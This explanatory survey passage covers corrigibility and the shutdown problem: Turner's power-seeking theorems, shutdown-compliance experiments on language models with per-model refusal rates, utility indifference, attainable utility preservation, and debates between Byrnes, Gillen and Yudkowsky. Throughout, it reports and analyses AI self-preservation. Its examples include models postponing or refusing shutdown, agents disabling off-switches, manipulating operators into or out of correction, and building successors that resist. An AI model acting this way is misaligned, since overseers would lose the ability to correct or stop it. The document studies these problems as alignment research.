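How much we can infer from this about real agents depends on the assumption that an agent's values for different worlds are independent. But an agent that likes one world will probably like a world that differs from it by a speck of dust. Random desires represent our ignorance about an agent, but they aren't a realistic model of where its desires come from.

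### Is the reward the agent's goal?

Turner's early work assumed that an agent's goal matches its reward function, an assumption he has since questioned. Reinforcement learning changes the network so that actions that lead to high reward become more likely, and the size of the reward affects how much each experience changes the network. Turner compares reward to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data. The network needn't represent the reward or try to get more of it. A robot rewarded for clean floors might come to care about clean floors, or it might just learn a habit of moving towards dirt.

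He now thinks that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is badly mistaken in treating reward as the agent's goal, and that the paper on retargetable rules makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. In May 2023 he added a note to his work on features, saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that the work is practically irrelevant to alignment. He also conceded to a critic, after long resisting the point, that reasoning about optimal policies at all had been misguided.

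Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting, but he reads them as results about a utility function inside the agent, defined over the outcomes the agent distinguishes when it plans. The theorems then describe agents that choose plans by, for example, how many diamonds each would produce. Whether a particular network contains anything like such a utility function is an empirical question.

This affects corrigible designs as much as dangerous ones. If designers reward a robot for how it acts rather than for the states it brings about, it may still learn a goal about states, because pursuing that goal happened to earn the same reward.

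### What shutdown tests measure

Experimenters can observe directly whether current language models stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents at work and observed how a model responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, which are benchmarks of software and command-line tasks, and SWE-chat, a collection of real developer conversations. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

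Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on the developer conversations and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. In separate runs without the signature check, most models complied less often. The experimenters also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during a task. Stopping in response to these requests was a mistake. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

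| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops on 32 fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be caution about who is asking. On Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and 22.0% prioritized the task. On SWE-bench Verified, 52.1% gave no reason. Doubt about the sender can't explain all of the resistance, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed the signature. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed the signature but postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix.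 Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons a model states don't establish its motive.

Earlier tests are similarly open to interpretation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds weak positive evidence in both. In one, which tested 16 models, a model could preserve its goal only through a harmful act, so it may simply have been solving the problem it was given. The review concludes that such evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to the scenario. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* similarly questions a test by Schlatter and colleagues, and interprets most of the results for twelve of the tested models as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

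None of these rates confirms or refutes a theorem about orbits. A low rate is compatible with the theorem because developers train models to follow instructions, so whatever goals the models have aren't an even sample of all permutations. A high rate wouldn't confirm it, since a model may carry on out of suspicion, habit or a misreading of the request. For example, when Kimi K3 received a token-budget warning together with an order to stop, it responded that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

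An experiment to test the tendency would have to vary the goals. Experimenters could train many agents in the same way on permuted versions of one reward, give each the same opportunity to avoid shutdown, and count how many took it. This would measure how training turns rewards into behaviour, but they would still need separate evidence about the goals the agents had learned.

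## The three-state correction problem: corrigibility under rewards on final states

In 2021 Turner analysed an environment in which an agent's goals concern only where it ends up. The environment is small enough to work out how many of these goals make the agent resist correction, and whether any useful goal avoids this.

The agent can be in one of three places, A, B or C, and starts in B. An episode lasts ten steps, and only the final state earns a reward. On its first move, the agent can go to A, stay in B, go to C, or disable correction. Unless it disables correction, people then replace its policy with one that takes it to A and keeps it there. If it disables correction, it can move freely among the three places until the episode ends. Nothing happens by chance, and the agent knows all of this in advance.

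Turner calls an agent *weakly corrigible* to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies leaves correction enabled, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do. Weak corrigibility offers little assurance, because an indifferent agent may still disable correction.

### Accepting one correction

Suppose the reward can depend on whether people have corrected the agent. The episode can then end with a corrected agent in A, or with a free agent in A, B or C. Accepting correction is strictly best only if "corrected in A" has the highest value of these four outcomes. If we permute four different values among the outcomes, this is true in a quarter of the permutations. If two outcomes share the highest value, accepting correction is never strictly best, so 1/4 is an upper limit. With n places instead of three, the limit is 1/(n + 1), or 1% for 99 places.

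Suppose the reward depends only on where the agent ends up. An agent that accepts correction gets the value of A. An agent that disables correction can still go to A, or to B or C if either is better. Accepting correction can therefore do as well as disabling it, but never better.

| Values to distribute among A, B and C | Arrangements where accepting ties | Arrangements where accepting is strictly best |
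|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 0 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 1 of 1 | 0 |

Turner gives 1/3 as the upper limit for weak corrigibility. As the table shows, this requires a single highest value.

When reward depends only on the final state, the agent accepts a correction that sends it to state A only if A was already one of its best final states. If A was its only best state, the correction changes nothing, because the agent would have gone there anyway. Correction is useful when several states tie for best, but the designers would then have to make their rewards exactly equal, which Turner considers unnatural.

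These limits also assume that people issue the same correction whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that the agent can steer people towards any k of the three corrections, and that the reward can again depend on whether they have corrected the agent. Accepting correction then makes k outcomes possible and disabling correction makes three possible, so accepting is best in k/(k + 3) of strict rankings. That is 1/4 for one correction, 2/5 for two and 1/2 for three. As k grows, the agent resists correction in fewer rankings because it can manipulate people into giving the correction it prefers.

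### Accepting every correction

Designers who are unsure what they want need an agent they can redirect to A, B or C. If the reward depends only on the final state, weak corrigibility to all three corrections requires each state to be at least as good as the other two. All three must then have the same value, so the agent has no reason to do any task. Strict corrigibility is impossible under such a reward, even for one correction.

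If the reward can depend on whether people have corrected the agent, strict corrigibility to all three is possible, but only if every corrected state is worth more than every free one. Suppose A, B and C are worth 5, 2 and 0 to a free agent, and correction adds 10. The worst corrected state is then worth 10 and the best free state only 5, so the agent accepts any correction. Such goals are rare. There are 720 ways to assign six different values to the six states, and only 36 of them (one in twenty) give the corrected states the three highest values.

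They also give the agent a reason to manipulate people into correcting it. Suppose people are satisfied with the agent and won't correct it unless it manipulates them into doing so. The agent gets 5 if it leaves them alone and at least 10 if it provokes a correction, so it provokes one. The same failure occurs in the model of Soares and colleagues, where the agent startles the operator because the reward for shutting down is too high.

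In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) found a similar effect in a trained agent. The agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it avoid unripe fruit from then on. When Hudson added a large reward for being updated, the agent often ignored a ripe fruit next to it and went after supervised fruit. Its behaviour was otherwise fairly close to what Hudson intended.

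### Why no fixed ranking of final states works

Turner describes this conflict as a form of incoherence. The term refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function if its preferences over lotteries meet four consistency conditions. A reward on final states gives the agent preferences of this kind that stay the same however the world works, but a corrigible agent's preferences would need to change with what people intend to do.

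| What people do if the agent doesn't interfere | Result of interfering | What a corrigible agent must prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct it | It stays uncorrected | Being corrected |
| Leave it alone | They correct it | Being uncorrected |

No fixed ranking can satisfy both rows.

One critic of Turner's argument proposed a third status, to separate an agent that has disabled correction from one that people have left alone. We could then rank "left alone" highest, "corrected" next and "disabled" lowest, which satisfies both rows. But an agent that could talk people out of a planned correction would do so, because the correction mechanism would stay intact and the agent would end up "left alone". To prevent this, "corrected" would have to rank above "left alone", and the agent would again have a reason to provoke corrections.

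The conflict disappears if an outcome includes how the final state came about. "People decided to correct the agent" and "the agent tricked people into correcting it" are then different outcomes, and a single ranking can put the first above evading correction and the second below being left alone. Turner's result therefore applies to lotteries over final states and doesn't rule out coherent preferences over trajectories that include the agent's actions. Another critic concluded that corrigibility concerns the methods an agent uses rather than the final state it reaches. Scoring the last action along with the last state isn't enough, because the agent has already disabled or provoked correction by then.

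A similar conflict arises for an agent in a hallway with a switch. People want it to walk to the left end when the switch is on L and to the right end when it is on R. They set the switch to R, change it to L once the agent is on its way, and change it back to R a minute later, so the agent turns around twice and passes the same spot several times. If it valued only its position, and each step took it somewhere better, it could never return to a spot it had left. New information can't explain the turns either, because we can assume that the agent knew from the start when people would flip the switch.

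We can remove the cycle by including the switch's position in the state, because the people flip the switch and the agent only responds. But if the agent gets 5 for reaching the right end under R and 3 for reaching the left end under L, it has a reason to keep the switch on R. This incentive disappears only if the two values are equal. People could instead give the agent a new utility function each time they flip the switch, but its current utility function might then give it a reason to stop them.

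### A ban on disabling correction

Turner's proof covers only rewards on the final state. If rewards accumulate over the whole episode, designers can penalise disabling correction. For example, one utility function over action-observation histories gives 0 to any history in which the agent disables correction, and otherwise gives the positive value of the place where the agent ends up. If the three places are worth 5, 2 and 1, even the worst correction is worth 1, which is more than the 0 for disabling, so the agent is strictly corrigible to all three. The agent also gets no bonus for being corrected.

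The ban is necessary for this result. Suppose we add up the values of the places over all the steps. If A is the best place, accepting a correction to A is strictly better than disabling correction, because an agent that disables correction first spends a step in B. But the agent still loses far more from a correction to the worst place than from that one step.

Turner regards the ban as a makeshift fix because the designers only identified the bad action and forbade it. A critic replied that the impossibility result suggests such bans may be needed in general.

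A ban works in the three-place environment because the agent has only one way to avoid correction. If it could also persuade people to cancel a correction to the place worth 1, it could go to the place worth 5 without breaking the rule. Hudson illustrates the problem with an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere turns these requests off. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse a request, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back over the tile to trigger more requests. Penalising both refusal and the button would solve this case, but designers can miss other ways of blocking a signal, such as the shelf in front of the warehouse robot's button.

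In a test based on this layout, Hudson used two kinds of shutdown tile, one for signals from the designated channel and one for other signals, each with its own button. The agent was supposed to disable only the other signals. It almost never did so under standard training, with small or large rewards for accepting updates, or when Hudson programmed it to always accept designated updates. Hudson's method, which scores each action as the agent chooses it, usually produced the intended behaviour.

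Soares and colleagues object to such bans even when the agent can't find a way around them. They compare adding a penalty to installing a cooling element that works against the heater in a toaster that burns bread. They think a program that searches for ways to defeat its operators is already wrongly designed, even if the search is sure to fail.

### Paying the agent for being corrected

Soares and colleagues examined a correction term called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for what it loses through correction. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would have a reason to seize the detonator before it misbehaved. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would have no such reason.

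Armstrong considers an event X that can turn out two ways, such as a quantum measurement that triggers the explosives if the result is 1. Let u be the AI's original utility function. Among possible worlds with the same history up to X, let U₁ be the average utility where the result is 1 and U₀ the average where it is 0. The new utility function v is

v = u − U₁ + U₀ if the result is 1, and v = u otherwise.

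If the AI expects a utility of 2 when the explosives go off and 10 when they don't, the designers add 8 to the utility of every world with an explosion. The expected utility is then 10 in both cases, so the probability of an explosion no longer affects it. The designers don't need to understand u to make this change, but they must be able to modify it.

The critic who proposed the third status combined it with a payment of this kind. Suppose an agent can get 5 in A if people leave it alone, and every state after it disables correction is worth −1. If people correct it to C and give it a new goal under which it can get only 1, a payment of 5 − 1 = 4 brings its total back to 5. The agent has a strict reason not to disable correction, and it gains nothing by provoking a correction.

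The agent also loses nothing by provoking a correction, as the critic acknowledged and Turner agreed. If people are going to correct the agent at the second step, it could manipulate them into making the same correction at the first step, then erase their memory of the manipulation. The final results are identical, so the agent is indifferent and may sometimes manipulate them. It won't do so if manipulation lowers the agent's reward at all, but if manipulation helps even slightly with its task, the compensating reward does nothing to prevent it.

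Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a general version for replacing one reward function R with another, R′. At the moment of the change, the agent receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′),

where V*(R) is the most it could still have expected under R, and V(R′) is what it expects under R′ with its own policy. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ afterwards. Their reward functions assign values to complete action-observation histories, so Turner's impossibility result doesn't cover them.

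One example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. Under its first reward, it loses a point if it asks a guest for identification or if a human check finds that it misjudged the guest's age. Under its second, it gains a point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband. If the robot maximises the total of the two, it gives everyone a wristband, which yields an expected 0.99 points per guest. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough yields about 0.50. If the robot instead changes from the first reward to the second after handing out the wristbands, the compensating reward cancels what it would gain from handing out extra ones, so it gives them only to guests who look old enough.

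The size of the reward for shutting down depends on when the designers calculate it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, in which the reward equals the value the robot expects once it has reached the button. Suppose it expects 3 at that point but 10 if it takes a route that avoids the button. A reward of 3 makes it indifferent to shutting down once it is at the button, but it will take the other route. The paper suggests basing the reward on the value the robot would expect if it avoided shutdown.

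A further refinement, *causal indifference*, evaluates each possible instruction as if somebody had set it from outside. According to *Human Control* (2023), causal indifference, unlike ordinary utility indifference, gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building machines that would resist it. But it gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. Armstrong and O'Rourke also treat indifference as less than corrigibility, since a corrigible agent would actively help people correct it.

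### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed it as a way to limit the damage from a badly specified reward. The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent can expect under auxiliary reward i if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

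PENALTY(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Here R is the ordinary reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and SCALE corrects for the size of the auxiliary rewards.

As a simplified example, suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, each of which gives 1 for being in a different one of the three places. A free agent can achieve 1 under each reward. An agent that people have corrected to A can achieve 1 under the reward for A and 0 under the other two, so the two agents' achievable rewards differ by 2 in total.

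If people are about to correct the agent, doing nothing leads to correction. The agent then incurs no penalty for accepting the correction, but a penalty of 2 for disabling it or talking people out of it. If people intend to leave the agent alone, doing nothing leaves it uncorrected, and provoking a correction incurs the penalty of 2. With a large enough λ, the agent prefers to be corrected when people are about to correct it and to stay uncorrected when they intend to leave it alone. No fixed reward on final states can produce both preferences. The same calculation works for a correction to C.

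AUP can do this because its penalty depends on how the environment works, including what people will do if the agent does nothing. Turner sees this as using information the environment already contains about people's preferences. Within any one environment, an AUP agent still maximises an ordinary reward on states and actions.

The penalty has to count gains in ability as well as losses. Escaping shutdown leaves an agent able to do more than it otherwise could, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. Turner and his co-authors tested this in a small grid where the agent earned a reward for reaching a goal. The episode ended after two steps, too soon to reach the goal, unless the agent disabled its off-switch. The best outcome was therefore to leave the switch alone and not reach the goal. With 30 random auxiliary rewards, the full version of AUP did this, but an ordinary learning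 agent and a version that penalised only losses both disabled the switch. The full version also passed four tests of other side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner.

A simpler version of AUP without a model of the environment failed the off-switch test because shutdown came a step too late for the penalty to reflect it. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent is on, with γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch immediately, it can expect 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so it can expect 249. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and being shut down is 250. The full version avoids this mistake by using a model to predict what happens if the agent does nothing for several steps.

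Raising λ above 1 also made the simpler version leave the switch alone, but then it never reached the goal in any test that had one. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary reward, and the penalty for this outweighed the reward of 1. Turner thinks AUP encourages an agent to accept shutdown only in a fairly narrow range of situations, where doing nothing leads immediately to shutdown. He considers AUP far from a robust solution for changes of policy.

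The penalty also measures only the original agent's abilities. That agent could build a second machine that gains power on its behalf, as *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* explains. The second machine can help or hinder the original agent just enough to keep the agent's measured abilities the same, so the penalty stays low.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version replaces the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts λ during use. If the target is harm in 5% of decisions, each harmful decision raises λ by 0.95 of a fixed step and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05 of that step. This keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below the target, provided a large enough λ makes the agent safe. The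 method is better suited to repeated decisions with recoverable mistakes than to protecting an off-switch, because an agent that disables the switch once may prevent any later adjustment.

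## Preferences about more than future states: Byrnes's proposal

In the three-state correction problem, no fixed ranking of final states gives an agent the preferences that corrigibility requires. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes reached a similar view in 2021 through different reasoning. He suspects that an agent with preferences only about future states cannot be corrigible, and he sketched an agent that also has other kinds of preferences.

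### What coherence arguments assume

Byrnes starts from *coherence arguments*, which try to show that an agent will waste resources, by its own standards, unless it acts as if it maximises a utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of Soares's paper on the shutdown problem, gives the example of a restaurant customer who pays a cent each time he swaps his pizza for another kind, and ends up back with a kind he had already paid to give up, so he has spent money and gained nothing.

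That verdict assumes that the customer cares which pizza he ends up with. Byrnes imagines a customer who doesn't care about pizza at all, but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. This customer's behaviour isn't self-defeating, because he is buying entertainment at a low price.

An agent with preferences about future states compares plans by how the world will be when each plan is over, or long afterwards. Byrnes calls these preferences *consequentialist*. Other preferences can depend on what happens during the plan, such as a preference for holding one's fork in the left hand. Byrnes thinks that people's ability to switch off an AI whenever they want also concerns what happens along the way.

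### A paperclip maximiser that leaves people in control

Byrnes's agent considers many plans and scores each one on how well it fits two ideas: "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It then carries out the plan with the best combined score. A ranking of future states can capture the first idea but not the second, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

| Plan | Paperclips | Are people in control at the end? | Do people remain in control throughout? |
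|---|---|---|---|
| Work as instructed | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Disempower people, then hand control back | 900 | Yes | No |
| Disempower people for good | 1,000 | No | No |

Suppose the agent scores each plan by the number of paperclips plus a bonus for people being in control. If the bonus depends only on whether people are in control at the end, the agent always prefers temporarily disempowering them to working as instructed. If it depends on people remaining in control throughout, the agent works as instructed as long as the bonus is worth more than 900 paperclips.

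Byrnes doesn't specify how the agent should combine the scores. If a takeover would yield a million paperclips, a bonus of 1,000 for control wouldn't prevent it. Giving control strict priority would solve this, but then the slightest improvement in the control score would outweigh any number of paperclips, and the agent might never make any. One critic objects that unless Byrnes specifies the exact trade-off, it is easy to imagine a different one for each situation and so overestimate how well the proposal would work.

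The agent would learn what "control" means from books and videos, much as people learn a concept like "going to the football game", which covers actions, expectations and results. The concept may break down in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes suggests that the agent could notice when the associations that make up the concept no longer fit together, and lower its rating of the plan or ask a person. He considers this a hard, open problem, and he isn't certain that "the humans remain in control" is exactly the right concept.

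Another critic expects the agent's planner to look for plans that fool the part of the agent that recognises control. Byrnes replies that the concept of control belongs to the agent's own motivation and isn't an external test. He compares the agent to Sally, who wants to save the rainforest and would refuse a machine that merely made her believe she had saved it. But Sally's colleague Ahmed may have a slightly different idea of what saving the rainforest means, and in strange enough cases each would oppose what the other did. An AI's concept of control could differ from its designers' in the same way.

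The agent also applies its concept of control to plans for modifying itself or building other AIs. It would reject a plan to build a successor that resists correction, because that plan would score badly, but it might still build one by accident. Utility indifference, by contrast, gives an agent no reason to use any resources to make its successors obey.

### Why Byrnes dropped the word "trajectories"

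Byrnes originally wrote about "preferences over trajectories", meaning whole histories of the world, including the agent's actions. One critic pointed out that Turner had found more power-seeking for trajectories than for states. The pixel world illustrates this for observation histories, which leave out the agent's actions. The critic's point also matters for Byrnes's broader sense of "trajectories", because an agent might want a particular sequence of events that takes a great deal of power to bring about.

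Someone else objected that the future contains records of the past. If a logbook records every event, a preference about how things happen is equivalent to a preference about what the logbook contains at the end. Byrnes considers two extreme cases. If the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will do so and behave like any other agent that pursues a future state. If nobody can tamper with it, the agent in effect has preferences about history, and the logbook is just an implementation detail.

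Byrnes then switched to the phrase "other kinds of preferences", because he meant only that something besides the future state should count. He also thinks it matters how far into the future an agent's preferences extend. An agent that cares about the world in ten years will almost certainly seek power, whatever it wants the world to be like. One that cares only about the next five seconds has much less use for power, and one that cares only about what it is doing right now has hardly any.

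### One preference and its variants

The theorems can apply to Byrnes's agent without giving any reason to expect it to seize control. Suppose the three plans in the table lead with certainty to three different histories, and the bonus for people remaining in control is 1,000. The histories are worth 1,100, 900 and 1,000. Of the six ways to assign these values, two make working as instructed the best plan, and four favour disempowering people, either temporarily or for good. The premises of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem hold and its conclusion is correct, but this agent has one of the two assignments that favour working as instructed.

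Preferences about courses of events are not, as a class, safer than preferences about future states, so whether Byrnes's proposal avoids power-seeking depends on which preference the agent has. The number of these preferences that favour power-seeking might still matter if designers couldn't reliably instil the one they intended. But, as with state-based rewards, that number doesn't predict which goal training would produce.

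### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained in 2018 how little coherence requires when utility functions can range over action-observation histories. Take any policy, and let h be the history so far and a the next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1, the maximum, at every step. Every policy therefore maximises some utility function, even the policy of a robot that just twitches.

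A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that the formula needs a small repair. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy is to sweep until someone presses the button and then stop. It has ten minutes to work and knows that someone will press the button in the third. If it obeys, it scores 2 for sweeping and 1 for stopping, a total of 3. If it cuts the wire in the first minute, it scores 0 for that minute and 1 for each of the nine minutes of sweeping that follow, a total of 9, so a utility function designed to reward obedience gives it a reason to cut the wire. The repair is to give the agent 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy. Obeying then still scores 3, but cutting the wire scores 0.

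Coherence alone is therefore compatible with corrigibility but does not ensure it, since an obedient robot and a defiant one each maximise some utility function of this kind. Shah concluded that arguments that AI is dangerous need further premises about which goals AIs will have. He also thinks people will probably build AIs that pursue goals.

Yudkowsky replied that training supplies the missing premise. He argued that almost any training environment scores an AI on later outcomes, so strategies that go in circles score poorly, and that evolution selected animals in the same way. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also defends a link between coherence and pursuing goals, while granting that any behaviour fits some utility function.

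Byrnes accepts that training on outcomes may produce AIs that care about outcomes, but he regards this as a separate premise that needs defending. He imagines a classroom stock market where the students don't care about the play money and just want the prices to show their favourite numbers. Nobody would take the easy profits available throughout the market. A critic answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who did care about profit.

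### What would happen if someone pressed the button

Corrigibility requires that people can switch off the AI, which is a claim about what would happen if they tried. If they never try, even a complete history can leave out whether they could have.

Byrnes suggested ranking histories so that the best is one where nobody presses the button, the next best is one where someone presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is one where someone presses it and the AI stays on. The critic who had cited Turner replied that this ranking gives an AI a reason to manipulate people into leaving the button alone. The ranking rewards a match between pressing and turning off, while people want the press to *cause* the AI to turn off.

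The critic also expressed the difference formally. Let d(π) be the trajectory that results from deploying the policy π, including the agent's actions. An objective u over policies depends only on consequences if there is some function v over trajectories such that

u(π) = v(d(π)).

Every objective of this form therefore gives the same score to an obedient robot and a defiant one when nobody presses the button and both leave the same history. Other objectives over policies can score them differently, because they can depend on what each robot would have done if someone had pressed it.

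One way to build such an objective is to fix a fact from outside and work out what follows. The table does this for five policies the warehouse robot might have. A corrigible robot should produce the results in the top row.

| Policy | If somebody presses the button | If the operator wants the robot off | If the operator wants the robot on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | Off | Off | On |
| Cut the wire | On | On | On |
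| Push a shelf in front of the button | Off | On | On |
| Talk the operator out of pressing | Off | On | On |
| Startle the operator into pressing | Off | Off | Off |

An objective that checked only the button would rule out cutting the wire but not the other three bad policies. The objective therefore has to depend on what the operator wants. Even then, a robot could satisfy it by hiding bad news so that the operator never learned of a reason to switch it off. Causal indifference also fails to rule this out.

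Objectives over policies form the broadest class, and most of them are useless. One of the critic's examples rewards a neural network for having a large number at a particular position in its 57th layer. As a class, these objectives need not favour staying on. For example, the pixel agent switches itself off if it flips pixel 1 first. If it flips pixel 2 first, it can face seven further situations with two possible moves in each. A policy must specify a move for all seven whichever pixel the agent flips first, so 2⁷ = 128 policies switch the agent off and 128 keep it on. Strict rankings of the policies therefore split evenly between the two outcomes, whereas action-observation histories favoured staying on by 8 to 1.

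But the 128 policies that switch the agent off all produce the same trajectory. They differ only in what the agent would have done in situations it never reaches. If we count only objectives that ignore such differences, the ratio is 8 to 1 again. Corrigibility depends on the few of these differences that concern how the agent would respond to people.

Byrnes says the concept he has in mind involves causes, counterfactuals and references to the AI itself. An AI that learned the ordinary human idea of control might learn these too, in which case its designers wouldn't need to write them down.

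### The case that corrigibility is anti-natural

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a preference for human control would survive in a highly capable agent. They restated their case in online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, parts of which appear in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" because it works against the abilities that make an agent good at solving problems. A capable planner gets around obstacles in ways its designers never considered, and those obstacles can include the designers' own safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that any exceptions designers try to make for situations where people want to correct the AI will be fragile. They think that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably ruin at least one of those properties.

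They add, as Bostrom argued, that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stop people from changing that goal. This is again a claim about most goals, so it doesn't rule out the exceptional goal Byrnes has in mind.

Their argument also draws on failed attempts to design an agent that switches from one utility function, U₁, to another, U₂, when someone presses a button. One such design maximises a combined function V, which equals U₁ if nobody has ever pressed the button and U₂ otherwise. As in the original shutdown problem, the agent tries to cause or prevent the press, depending on which function is easier to satisfy. Designers could rescale the functions so that the agent expects the same utility from each, but after a setback it would expect less from U₁ and would have a reason to press the button itself.

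In their restatement, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the button as one example of the broader problem of building an agent that adjusts its preferences by observing people. Such an agent might remove the mechanism that adjusts its preferences, or manipulate people into expressing wishes that are easy to satisfy. It might also predict what it would eventually learn, act on that at once, and ignore people who protested that the learning had gone wrong. Mathematicians at several workshops found no good solution, though Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the problem has received far less effort than string theory.

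These failures are relevant to Byrnes's proposal because V depends on history, specifically on whether anyone has *ever* pressed the button. That dependence was not enough to make the agent corrigible. But V doesn't score plans by whether people remain in control, so its failure doesn't show that a preference for human control is impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a 2024 experiment in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, behavior they had long predicted. A critic of the restatement responds that researchers later found similarly capable models that didn't resist, so capability alone doesn't explain the resistance. Another critic distrusts the toy models because they assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and a clean separation of beliefs from goals. This critic thinks the conditions don't describe people or language models well.

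### A dispute about what Yudkowsky assumes

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and some others assume that a superintelligent AI will by default care only about future states. He traces the disagreement to this assumption and believes it is why Yudkowsky considers corrigibility anti-natural.

In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2*, Jeremy Gillen called this a straw man, arguing that Yudkowsky never says an AI's preferences must all be about future outcomes. Yudkowsky's coherence essay usually makes clear what the person in each example cares about, such as the number of lives saved in a hospital. It even allows that someone can consistently value the feeling of certainty while deciding. Byrnes replied that we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from its coherence until we know what its utility function ranges over, so Yudkowsky's conclusions must rely on some assumption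 about that. Byrnes wasn't persuaded, but he added a note that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

Earlier work gives Gillen some support. Soares and colleagues defined their utility functions over actions and observations from the start, and so did Armstrong and O'Rourke, so a restriction to future states can't explain why those designs fell short. Byrnes corrected his 2021 essay when a commenter pointed this out about indifference methods. Gillen and Byrnes agree that advanced AIs will probably have some preferences about outcomes and some about other things. They disagree more about how easily the latter would last.

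### Would the mixture last?

Byrnes thinks an AI could win a contest with other AIs without being purely consequentialist, despite the worry that AIs with purely consequentialist preferences would outcompete the rest. The mathematician John von Neumann had mixed preferences, as all people do, but Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million sped-up copies of von Neumann could stop any rival AI from coming into existence.

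Another worry is that an AI's goals about outcomes would override its other preferences when it reflected on them, modified itself or designed a successor. Gillen argues that an AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to build successors that want the same, but an AI that is only averse to committing murder *itself* has no such reason to pass on its aversion. He compares this aversion to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels that disgust may be happy to let another person pick them up, and may want to lose the feeling if it gets in the way of other goals.

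Byrnes answers that an AI can want the world to keep a certain property continuously. If it wants people to retain power at every moment, it has a reason to build successors that want this too. An AI that only wants people to have power eventually might lock them up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it over later.

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, offered integrity as a counterexample to Gillen's comparison with disgust. Suppose a developer asks an AI that deeply values honesty and loyalty to build a successor with the same values, and to say so if it wouldn't really try. Greenblatt expects such an AI to pass its values on, or at least to be honest about its reluctance. Gillen agreed that this would work, but he attributed it to the instructions and the AI's wish to respect what the developer wants, neither of which would support an aversion on its own.

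Byrnes and Gillen also disagree about loopholes. Byrnes compares the AI to a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend and uses their intelligence to be one. He rejects the picture of an AI that grudgingly follows a rule while searching for ways around it. Gillen replies that even an enthusiastic agent looks for plans that satisfy all its preferences at once, and some of these plans would look like loopholes to anyone else.

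Byrnes takes the worry about training most seriously. Reward functions usually depend only on an AI's visible behaviour, so they can give the same reward to an AI that avoids doing harm and one that avoids getting caught. He expects powerful AIs trained this way to learn to avoid getting caught. He believes the human brain's reward system instils compassion, and he hopes a different kind of reward function could similarly instil a sincere preference in an AI. Nobody yet knows how to write such a function.

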